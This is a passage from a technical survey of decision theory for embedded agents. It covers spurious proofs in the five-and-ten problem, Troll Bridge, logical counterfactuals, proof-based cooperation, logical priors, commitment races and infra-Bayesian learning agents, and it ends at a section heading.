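An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. The world is a short program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent knows this program and its own. In *Embedded Agency*, the agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a certain sum and taking the $10 leads to a smaller one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

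Such a proof can exist, even though it seems that there should be none. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds the proof. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The world pays out $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Since "the agent takes the $10" is false, the second half of P is true as well.
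5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent can prove everything in steps 1 to 5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error. It takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. This statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, since in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Researchers call such a proof spurious. More time to search doesn't help, because the agent takes the $5 only if it searches long enough to find the proof.

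The mirror image of P says that taking the $10 yields $10 and taking the $5 yields nothing. The same argument does not prove it, because the agent's program takes the $5 if it finds a proof in favour of doing so and takes the $10 only by default. If the program checked first for a proof in favour of the $10, the same reasoning would lead it to take the $10, but with no better justification.

One possible fix is to have the agent look for any proof about what its options lead to, starting with the shortest. In this simple world, the genuine proof that $5 leads to $5 and $10 leads to $10 is very short, so the agent finds it first. But if the world program reached the same results by a long calculation, the genuine proof would be longer, while the spurious one would bypass the calculation and stay short.

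Another proposed solution, that a real agent is never quite certain about its situation or its hardware, often fails too. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason the same way about the case in which it does. A small chance of malfunction can also mislead an agent about its alternatives. Suppose an agent turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because damaged agents get into trouble, and so it keeps turning left. Although its probability of turning right is no longer zero, its estimate of how that would go is based on the damage rather than on the road itself.

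One proposal in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* is to search for proofs without using the agent's source code as an axiom, so that the agent can't work out in step 2 what it would do. One reader accepted that this seems to work, but objected that it restores the barrier between the decision process and everything else. That puts the agent back in the position of Alexei, who is separate from his environment, while real agents are part of their environment, as Emmy is.

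Two repairs do better. The first makes the agent take the option for which it can prove the highest payoff. It can easily prove that taking the $10 leads to $10. If it could prove that taking the $5 led to more than that, it would take the $5, get only $5 and refute the proof, so no such proof exists if its logic is consistent. The second repair, the chicken rule, makes the agent immediately take any option it proves it will not take. An agent with a consistent logic can then never prove what it will do, so step 2 fails.

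### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge, which Abram Demski set out using results by Sam Eisenstat, is a problem for both repairs. An agent can cross a river by a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely, or wade through the water, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a result of −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the first version, this means that the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the option for which it can prove the highest payoff.

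Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, the result is −10".

1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent can prove that wading is worth 0, so it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing is worth 10 or 0.
3. PA therefore proves that crossing is worth −10 and that it is worth something else. By following the agent's program, PA can also prove that the agent crosses. So PA proves that two different numbers are equal, which makes it inconsistent.
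4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the result is −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true. The agent can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem B is provable.
6. The agent proves that crossing is worth −10 and wading is worth 0, and it wades.

If PA is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, the bridge is safe. The agent's refusal is still understandable, because it can't prove that PA is consistent and has no way to weigh small risks. But its certainty that the bridge would have exploded looks wrong, because the agent is reasoning as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

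A second version gives the agent probabilities. The agent treats whatever it has proved as certain, takes the option with the higher expected utility, and wades if there is a tie. It also follows a chicken rule, crossing if its probability of crossing is zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent has proved B, it values crossing at −10, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and then the bridge would blow up. B is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem the agent is again certain of it. The agent would refuse to cross even if the utility of an explosion were only −0.000001, because it regards an explosion as inevitable if it crosses.

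Small changes to the agent do not help. If the agent crosses when there is a tie, the troll can punish that too. An agent that doesn't know every logical truth still faces the problem if it believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. The agent could sometimes cross at random to see what happens, but the troll can count randomness as a dumb reason to cross. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross again.

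The case began as an objection to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that, roughly, proof lengths can distinguish the real consequences of an act from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a choice between two acts. The first has a payoff of 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the second has a payoff of 5. The paper concludes that the conjecture treats a spurious consequence as real, and argues that we should trust our intuition that it is spurious rather than suppose that the example is too unusual for intuition to be reliable.

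Troll Bridge closely resembles the smoking lesion. In both cases, an internal fault (a lesion or an inconsistent logic) would make the agent more likely to act in a certain way and also lead to a bad result. The agent avoids the act because it would be a sign of the fault. Proof-based agents share this behavior with EDT because both evaluate an act by assuming it and seeing what else must then be true.

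Some readers think the agent's reasoning is sane. They argue that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up. The reply is that one should work out an act's consequences before judging it insane. A chess player who judged first might reject a good move because it looked insane, when it looked insane only because the player was going to reject it.

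A more practical suggestion is for the agent to reflect that it is usually reasonable, expect to cross for a good reason, and stop thinking there. But further thought is usually worthwhile, so the agent needs a reason to stop. If its reason is that it has seen where the argument leads, it already has the proof and would have to disregard it.

The probabilistic version is not a fair problem in the sense used earlier, because two agents can both cross and get different results depending on why they crossed. That makes it weaker evidence against a theory than a case like Bomb. The first version is harder to dismiss, since its payoffs depend only on the act and on a fact of arithmetic. Giving up the chicken rule would also allow the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent, which are much more common. Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for theories with a separate account of what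 each act would bring about. Such an account could imply that crossing is safe.

### Do logical counterfactuals exist?

An agent that can prove what it will do would need an account of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a false mathematical statement were true. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein found "some reason for optimism" in recent ideas about logical counterfactuals and policies, and called many of the remaining problems "concrete and approachable". Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares based functional decision theory (FDT) on such counterfactuals, and described the problem of working out which ones are true as technical, not philosophical.

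In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (October 2026), Jessica Taylor argues that the difficulty is philosophical. Taylor considers counterfactuals about computer programs. A theory such as PA can prove the output of any program that halts, so supposing that the program returned something else contradicts the theory. Taylor argues that the problem of saying what would follow is difficult, impossible or ill-posed, and believes that it is ill-posed. On this view, the counterfactuals that FDT needs do not exist, so FDT is ill-defined and nobody can adequately formalise it. The argument applies to FDT as the 2017 paper formulates it, not to its predecessors TDT and UDT.

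Supposing that a program returns something other than its actual output leaves open which other mathematical facts would change. For example, an agent runs program A, and Newcomb's predictor runs program B, which is faster and provably always gives the same answers. Both return "one box". Suppose that A had returned "two boxes". If we keep the theorem that A and B agree, B also returns "two boxes", and the closed box is empty. If we instead keep the fact that B returns "one box", the closed box still contains the million. Both the theorem and the fact about B are truths of arithmetic, and arithmetic gives no reason to keep one and drop the other. FDT recommends taking one box only if we keep the theorem.

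*A basic argument against free will* also rejects every theory of logical counterfactuals, arguing that their suppositions are illogical. One reader responded to its parallel argument against causal counterfactuals by asking why a decision theory should require more than considering hypotheses. That is a good question when the agent doesn't know what it will do, but it is harder to apply to an agent that has already refuted one of the hypotheses.

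Alexander Kocurek gives the most detailed defence in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, although he favours CDT. He first argues that most agents don't need to suppose anything impossible. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to one particular mathematical function, which could not have given a different output. But it can also mean "whichever algorithm I use", and I could have used a different one. On the second reading, "if my algorithm had recommended two boxes" describes a possible situation. Kocurek thinks FDT, read this way, arguably still gives the verdicts its supporters want in the standard cases.

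The first reading matters only for agents that are certain which function they run. Few people are, but an AI system with access to its source code might be, and FDT was originally meant to provide a decision theory for artificial agents. The second reading may also have a problem. If I had used a different algorithm, a copy of me in another room might still have used the old one, and then my choice would no longer be tied to the copy's.

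Kocurek's second argument is that impossible suppositions are manageable. Philosophers have several theories of them, some using impossible worlds and others adding mathematical facts to causal models. Schwarz had worried that such suppositions would break the rules of probability. If we suppose that a statement S is both true and false, S and "not S" each seem to get a probability of 1, though their probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek answers that "not" can mean something different in the agent's supposition than in the rules of probability, so the rules still hold. More generally, he thinks that supposing something impossible means reinterpreting the words used to state it. An agent can then find out what would follow by trying out interpretations that make the supposition true. He concedes that the range of interpretations is vast and that which ones are reasonable depends on the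 context. In the example of the two programs, A and B still agree under one reasonable interpretation but not under another.

*clarifying logical counterfactuals* suggests instead erasing information about the agent until more than one option is consistent with what remains. One still has to decide what to erase, including whether to erase B's output along with A's. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* notes that FDT has no axiomatic formal system yet, but speculates that its scope may be narrow enough for someone to construct one. These replies give some reason to doubt Taylor's claim that nobody could adequately formalise FDT, though they do not show that anyone has done so.

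### Searching for both proofs at once

Other researchers are trying to improve agents that reason by proof. They often test these agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. The study of such games is called open-source game theory. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the early work on FDT, reported on a tournament between such programs. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

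Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it might seem that each would fail to find a proof about the other and defect. Let P be "both cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and the two FairBots cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 3 instead of the 1 it would get if both defected. The self-fulfilling reasoning that loses money in the five-and-ten problem helps the FairBots here.

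In late 2026, transhumanist_atom_understander's *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* objected to the word "otherwise" in FairBot's rule. A program can't learn that no proof exists just by searching, so anyone running FairBot has to pick an arbitrary point at which it gives up. A default of this kind also made the agent in the five-and-ten problem treat its two options differently. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so these programs would always cooperate. The proposed alternative is to search for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time and act on whichever turns up first. If PA were inconsistent, the choice would then depend on the order of the search.

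The first attempt, published on 28 November, was a program that searches for a proof that its opponent's cooperation is provable and for a proof of its own cooperation. It cooperates if it finds the proof about its opponent first and defects if it finds the proof about itself first. The program cooperates with a copy of itself and with an opponent that always cooperates. But unless PA is inconsistent, it can never find the proof that would make it defect, so it runs forever against an opponent that always defects. A colleague, Vivek Hebbar, had predicted that the new design would only reproduce the old programs, and the author reported the attempt as a dead end.

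A second version followed on 3 December in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*. Its condition for cooperating is a proof that the opponent cooperates, and its condition for defecting is that a proof of the opponent's defection comes before any proof of its own. This program cooperates with itself and defects against an opponent that always defects. It doesn't exploit an opponent that always cooperates, so it gets 3 where it could have had 5. The author found the two conditions by brute-force computer search and has no rationale for them. Anthropic's model Claude found a lemma for the proof that two copies cooperate, after the author's software timed out. The new program removes the arbitrary default in one game, but it is still an open question what "I should" means in other decision problems, including the five-and-ten problem.

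### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

The agents in these cases run into trouble by proving things about themselves. Mathematical facts unrelated to the agent can also cause problems, especially for UDT, which ignores the agent's observations when choosing a policy.

In the logical version of counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. It gives you $10,000 if the digit is even and it predicted that you would pay $100 on learning that the digit was odd. The digit is odd, and the predictor asks you for the $100.

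Let p be the probability an agent gives to the digit being odd. A willingness to pay is worth

10,000 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10,000 − 10,100p

If the agent has no idea what the digit is, p is 0.5 and being willing to pay is worth $4,950, the same as with a coin. This value stays positive until p reaches about 0.99. But for an agent that has calculated the digit, p is 1 and being willing to pay is worth −$100.

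UDT does not determine which p to use, because Dai did not say how much calculation the agent's "mathematical intuition" should involve. A UDT agent that can't work out the digit pays, while one with enough computing power refuses.

The case for paying is that developers who don't know the digit have the same reason to build a system that pays as they would if the offer depended on a coin flip. If many predictors made such offers using different digits, about half the digits would be even, and a system that always paid would average $4,950 per offer. The case for refusing is that the digit, unlike a coin flip, could not have come out differently, so an agent that pays because of this digit loses $100 in every possible world. Anyone who finds that decisive has to explain why developers who don't know which worlds are possible should build a system that refuses.

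### Agent simulates predictor

In a related case, an agent can lose money because it has extra computing power. The case, called "agent simulates predictor", is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent follows UDT and has far more computing power than the predictor. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Gary Drescher proposed it on a private mailing list in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev published it in May 2011.

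1. The predictor knows how the agent makes decisions, but lacks the power to simulate it. It relies on general reasoning about what such an agent would do.
2. The agent simulates the predictor in full, and so calculates whether the closed box contains the million.
3. The agent now regards the contents as a mathematical fact that holds whatever it chooses. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it takes both.
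4. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, because it knows that the agent is able to simulate it and will treat the result as settled. It leaves the closed box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. If it had been unable to simulate the predictor, and the predictor had therefore expected it to take one box, it would have received $1,000,000.

For the agent, simulating the predictor is much like looking into a transparent box. UDT handles transparent boxes by ignoring what the agent sees, but it doesn't ignore what the agent calculates, and this agent learned the contents of the box by calculation. Some researchers think cases like this are easier to work on than logical counterfactuals in general, because there is at least a clear test of success, which is whether the agent leaves with the million.

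An obvious repair is to have the agent choose a policy after only a little calculation and then stick to that policy whatever it works out later. It could adopt the policy of taking one box even if a simulation shows what the predictor did. If the predictor can follow the short calculation that led to this policy, it fills the box. Dai proposed a theory along these lines, UDT2, on the same mailing list in 2011.

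### Logical priors

An agent that chooses its policy early needs probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. These probabilities form a logical prior, an idea Slepnev described in notes from a MIRI workshop in September 2013. Logical updatelessness means keeping to a policy chosen with a logical prior, whatever the agent later proves. *Embedded Agency* lists it as an open problem because UDT uses standard probability theory, which is poorly suited to logical uncertainty.

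The standard rules of probability assign probability 1 to every provable statement, so an agent that obeyed them perfectly would already know every digit of pi. A logical prior therefore has to break these rules, and there are many ways to do that. Its probabilities depend on how long the agent has been thinking, which axioms it started from, and which proofs it looked for first. Suppose one agent fixes its prior after calculating a million digits of pi, and another after calculating a thousand. If a mugger asks both for $100 because of how the 900,000th digit turned out, the first agent refuses and the second pays. Nothing in the decision problem makes either prior the correct one.

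Fixing the prior very early leads to absurd choices. An agent whose prior dates from before it learned to multiply might give a probability of 0.5 to 17 × 23 being even. It would then pay $100 to a mugger who would have given it $10,000 if the product had been even, although anyone can check that the product is 391. Fixing the prior late brings back the trouble with predictors, because by then the agent may have calculated what the predictor did. The best time to fix the prior also varies, since a delay that is harmless with a slow and thorough predictor may be too long with a quick one.

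A logical prior also has to include some picture of the impossible worlds it gives weight to. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have paid $10,000, and dollars and predictors would presumably have worked as usual. But further calculation shows there is no such world. *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* points to a 2023 draft by Martín Soto, who describes in an appendix how treating such worlds as real seems metaphysically impossible. Soto seemed interested in finding impossible worlds that would remain stable no matter how much computing power one applied to them.

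### Commitment races

When two agents are trying to predict each other, each has a reason to settle its policy before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, described this problem in 2019 under the name "commitment races". For example, suppose two agents are dividing something worth 10, and each can compromise or insist on a larger share. The first number in each cell is the payoff to agent 1:

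| | Agent 2 compromises | Agent 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 compromises | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Agent 1 insists | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

If agent 1 has committed to insisting and agent 2 works this out, agent 2 does best to compromise and take 2 instead of 0, while agent 1 gets 8. Agent 2 would have done better if agent 1 had expected it to insist regardless. As with the simulated predictor, the agent that worked out what the other would do ends up worse off.

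So each agent is under pressure to commit early, before it learns what the other has done. An agent that commits after a moment's thought may know very little about its opponent. Let q be the probability it gives to the other agent compromising. Insisting is worth 8q and compromising is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q, so insisting looks better whenever q is above 0.4. If both agents start with a q of 0.5, both commit to insisting and get nothing. An agent that is updateless about logic may be especially prone to this, since its policy is to disregard what it works out later.

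Conditional commitments partly solve this problem. Like a pair of FairBots, each agent could commit itself to compromising if it can prove that the other will compromise, and to insisting otherwise. Two such agents get 5 each, and an agent that commits to insisting gets nothing when it meets one of them, which removes the reward for committing first. But this works only if both agents recognise the same division as a compromise. If one thinks an equal split is fair and the other thinks its greater contribution entitles it to 7, each can insist because it sees the other's demand as unfair, and both get nothing.

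## Theories limited to problems an agent can learn

Most of the counterexamples so far concern a single decision by an agent that already knows how its situation works. Some researchers have responded by studying agents that face many decisions and have to learn. They define a class of problems and prove that a certain kind of agent eventually does well on every problem in it.

### Regret bounds

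A learning agent's success is usually measured by its regret, the difference between what the best policy in hindsight would have earned and what the agent earned. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and a player doesn't know which is which. Each pull of the worse machine adds an average of $0.40 to the player's regret. A player who always picks at random has linear regret, which grows by an average of $0.20 per round. If a better player's regret after T rounds is √T dollars, it is $100 after 10,000 rounds and $1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round falls from $0.01 to $0.001.

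A regret bound is a theorem that limits regret in every environment in a given class. Unlike a verdict, it doesn't identify the right option in any particular round, and the agent may choose badly while it learns. No case inside the class can refute the theorem, so a critic has to argue that the class leaves out cases that matter, or that regret compares the agent with the wrong alternative.

The second complaint has some force in problems like Newcomb's. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice in which option 1 pays 0.25 + 0.5p and option 2 always pays 0.25p more, where p is the probability that the agent takes option 1. An agent certain to take option 1 earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, since option 2 would have paid 1. An agent certain to take option 2 earns 0.25 and has no regret. Minimising regret here therefore means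 earning as little as possible. This kind of regret compares the options with the prediction held fixed, as two-boxers do. If the prediction varies with the policy, the agent that takes option 1 has no regret. So we can't use a regret bound to settle Newcomb's problem without first choosing which comparison to make.

### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

Guarantees for Bayesian learners, which update probabilities over a list of hypotheses, usually assume that a true hypothesis is on the list. This assumption is doubtful when the environment contains a predictor or other agents as complex as the learner. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to address this. Its hypotheses can leave parts of the environment unspecified.

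In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a credal set, which *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) defines as a closed convex set of probability distributions ("convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member). The agent values each option at the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, then chooses the option with the highest value. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, and between 40% and 60% are red. A bet that pays $100 on red is then worth $40, as is the same bet on black. If the urn is known to be half red, either bet is worth $50. Many people prefer the known urn whichever colour wins, which no single probability of drawing red from the other urn can explain.

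On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", and gave Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging as examples. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works through both. It scores outcomes as losses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and starts with an agent that has no idea what a perfect predictor foresaw. If the agent does something the predictor did not foresee, that world is contradictory. Its probability drops to zero and it adds nothing to the expected loss. In Newcomb's problem:

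- *One box.* If the predictor foresaw one box, the agent gets the million and the loss is 0. If it foresaw two, the world is contradictory and the loss is again 0. The worst case is 0.
- *Both boxes.* If the predictor foresaw one box, the world is contradictory and the loss is 0. If it foresaw two, the agent gets $1,000 and the loss is 1. The worst case is 1.

The agent therefore takes one box. In the comments on *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, a reader asked how this differs from EDT that assigns zero probability to mistaken predictions. The reply was that the two don't differ in Newcomb's problem but do in counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, let the loss be 0 for winning $10,000, 0.99 for ending with nothing, and 1 for paying $100.

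| | Predictor foresaw paying | Predictor foresaw refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse after tails | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the agent pays when the predictor foresaw refusal, the tails half is contradictory and only the heads half counts, which gives 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The agent pays the mugger, as UDT recommends. It also refuses the XOR blackmailer, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.010 instead of 0.011.

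One critic objected that deleting the contradictory worlds by hand just returns the answer the modeller put in. This fairly describes the Newcomb calculation. Kosoy replied that the advance is in learning. If an infra-Bayesian agent has the right model among its hypotheses and achieves low regret over many rounds, it must end up taking one box, whereas ordinary learning agents can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games of this kind.

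### The excluded cases

The guarantee covers only some versions of the transparent boxes problem. In one version, a perfect predictor leaves the box empty only if it expects the player to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The infra-Bayesian agent finds the best policy, which is to take only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it contains the million, and collects $1,001,000.

In another version, the predictor supplies the million only if it expects the player to take one box on seeing it. The agent fails here because it considers the hypothesis that the predictor expects it to take both boxes. Under this hypothesis, the million is never there, so the agent never gets to act on seeing it and can do nothing to contradict the hypothesis. The hypothesis is also the worst case for every policy. So the agent expects an empty box, takes the $1,000, and has no preference about what to do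 if the million appears.

The theorem requires every worse policy to differ from the best one in at least one situation that does arise under the worse policy. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* calls this condition pseudocausality. Kosoy calls essentially the same condition stability and uses "pseudocausal" for a stricter one. The second version violates the condition because players who would take both boxes never see the million. Parfit's hitchhiker also violates it if the driver is infallible, since a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches town. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that case, even though many people think paying is clearly right there.

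Kosoy defends the exclusion, arguing that an agent cannot learn unless it drops a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. On this view, the definition of a fair problem should include such a condition. Kosoy also points out that real agents are never certain which problem they face, and that a little noise is enough to bring the excluded case back into scope. Suppose the predictor supplies the million 1% of the time even to players it expects to take both boxes. An agent that always takes one box on seeing the million then contradicts the pessimistic hypothesis whenever the million appears, so the hypothesis loses 1% of its weight each round and has less than 1% left after 500 rounds.

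This answer is weaker against better predictors. If the predictor errs only once in a million rounds, the same reduction takes five million rounds. The theorem also doesn't help in Bomb, where nobody will ever predict the player again. It gives no guarantee for a single encounter with a nearly perfect predictor, which is the kind of case the earlier theories disagreed about.

### Disambiguative decision theory

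In 2025 Kosoy put several decision theories into one formal framework and named the infra-Bayesian one disambiguative decision theory (DDT). In this framework, FDT starts with a separate probability distribution for each policy, representing what would happen if the agent's procedure returned that policy, whereas DDT starts with one set of beliefs covering everything the agent might do. To evaluate a policy, a DDT agent deletes whatever conflicts with it, without rescaling what is left, and then takes the worst expected loss. The theory is named for this deletion, which removes any ambiguity about which policy the agent is following.

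Pooling the distributions of any FDT problem into one set turns it into a DDT problem. Kosoy's main result is that for every stable problem, the two theories agree once the problem repeats often enough. In one example, a predictor tosses a coin and shows it to an agent, who presses A, B or C. Button C pays $3. A and B pay $4 if the predictor thinks the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. A CDT or EDT agent that thinks it equally likely to press any button values A and B at a third of $4 each, so it presses C. With enough repetition, DDT agrees with FDT that the agent should press the same $4 button whichever way the coin lands.

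DDT has an advantage over FDT because it needs no logical counterfactuals. But Kosoy uses FDT as the standard of correctness while holding that FDT is ill-defined at a deeper level. To avoid this tension, Kosoy suggested testing instead whether a theory's followers would gain by binding themselves in advance, as CDT's followers would in Newcomb's problem.

Adding the same amount to every loss can change DDT's recommendation, because deleted worlds still count as zero. Kosoy described an idealised version without this defect, but thinks this version is incompatible with learning because tiny changes in probability can reverse its choices.

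### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems without changing states (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). The agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary two-armed bandits (choices between two slot machines) when both had the same single prior.

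In a harder bandit problem, an unknown and possibly hostile process reset the chances of winning each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guaranteed at least a 0.4 chance of winning. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of Bayesian agents certain of one extreme combination of chances. However, as Aryal and colleagues note, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent also never switches, even if arm 1 would keep winning more often.

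In Newcomb's problem, the open box held $1 and the closed box held either $10 or nothing, so one-boxing pays more if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested, over 1,000 episodes. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. EDT also recommends one-boxing here, so the result distinguishes the agent only from CDT.

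The most informative test was a two-armed bandit problem with a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether its world was risky, while Bayesian agents started with a probability that it was.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
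|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent from a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds the agent's median regret was about 100 times that of a well-informed Bayesian. When the misinformed Bayesian explored using Thompson sampling, a standard method, its catastrophe rate fell only to 64.5%. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear.

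Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, prove a better bound by instead comparing the learner with the best reward that someone who knew the true credal set could guarantee. By that measure, always choosing arm 2 in the hostile bandit brings no regret, even if arm 1 yields 0.7 every round and arm 2 only 0.4. In one special case, where linear equations link the arms to the average outcomes, they give an algorithm that runs in a practical amount of time and whose regret grows roughly as √T. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for them and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

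### Learning from rewards actually received

The theory of bounded inductive rationality avoids counterfactuals altogether. Oesterheld and colleagues define rewards only for the options an agent takes. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. A rational agent must meet two conditions:

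- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it again and again, and may go on rejecting it only if its rewards in those tests fall short of its promises by an ever-growing total.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, and the highest bidder controls the choice, pays its bid and keeps the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each receives a small allowance so that it can bid again.

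This agent doesn't need to know every mathematical truth. If it repeatedly chooses between a fixed sum and a payoff equal to a distant binary digit of pi that it can't predict, it learns to value the digit at 0.5. It can also handle a choice between a certain 0.5 and an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program rejects it. An agent that knew all logical truths would contradict itself there, because knowing its choice would make it choose differently. The learning agent finds that the uncertain option never pays when taken, and settles on the certain 0.5.

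Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an easily identified option always yields at least a certain reward when taken, their agent will average at least that reward. The agent therefore learns to take one box from a reliable Newcomb predictor. The same theorem implies that it learns to pay the XOR blackmailer, because a homeowner who pays after receiving the letter never loses more than $1,000. Anyone who thought XOR blackmail refuted EDT will count this result against the new theory too. Two such agents playing a prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate, but the theory does not require them to.

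### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do, so the agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues endorse this as evidential reasoning. They prove that such agents converge to a stable pattern in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, provided those beliefs have a "grain of truth", meaning they give the actual universe positive probability.

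That condition is hard to meet when agents learn about each other. Adding one agent's strategy to another's hypotheses changes the second agent's best strategy, and the first agent's hypotheses may not include the new one. Meulemans and colleagues construct a class of hypotheses that avoids this loop, but only for idealised agents that consider every computable universe.

Simpler designs can fail to learn even a trivial environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) modify AIXI, Hutter's idealised learner, which treats itself as outside its environment. Their version predicts its own actions and percepts together, and they place it in an environment that repeats each action back as a reward. For some sequences of actions, its predictions never converge to this rule. An adversary chooses the actions in this proof, so the agent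 might never produce such a sequence itself. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 restores learning in deterministic environments, but Wyeth and Hutter leave random ones as an open problem.

Convergence also doesn't answer the older objections to EDT, since better predictions would not stop an evidential agent from paying the XOR blackmailer.

### Priors and permitted values

All these agents need starting assumptions that their theories do not fully determine. In the trap experiment, the researchers chose to have the agent assume the worst about whether its world was risky but use ordinary probabilities for which arm was better. Meulemans and colleagues favour simple universes, which makes similar agents more likely and so strengthens the case for cooperating. Kosoy accepts that the prior is subjective, since each prior does best in the environments it favours, and expects reasonable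 measures of simplicity to give similar results. Wei Dai finds an arbitrary prior unsatisfying. The choice of assumptions matters less once an agent has learned for a long time, but it may determine what the agent does early on, when a single mistake could be fatal.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, developed a later theory for agents that reason about which computations the physical universe runs. According to Kosoy, such an agent would take one box in a repeated version of the transparent problem that the ordinary theory excludes. But the physicalist theory, as first proposed, requires monotonicity, meaning that an agent can never consider it worse for an additional computation to run. If experiences are computations, the agent cannot prefer that a life of unrelieved suffering not exist, as many people would. Kosoy has called this conflict with human preferences the strongest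 objection to the theory and said that every known solution involved accepting something philosophically strange. In 2025, *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* called the requirement the theory's biggest limitation and proposed new definitions that remove it.

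## What the rate of new counterexamples shows

Philosophers and AI researchers have been publishing counterexamples to decision theories for more than fifty years. Kment writes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that the apparent counterexamples to causal decision theory (CDT) "have proliferated in the recent literature". How strongly this suggests that the whole field is immature depends on how many cases there are, how much they differ, and whether a new case always counts against a theory.

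### Thirty cases, 1969 to 2026

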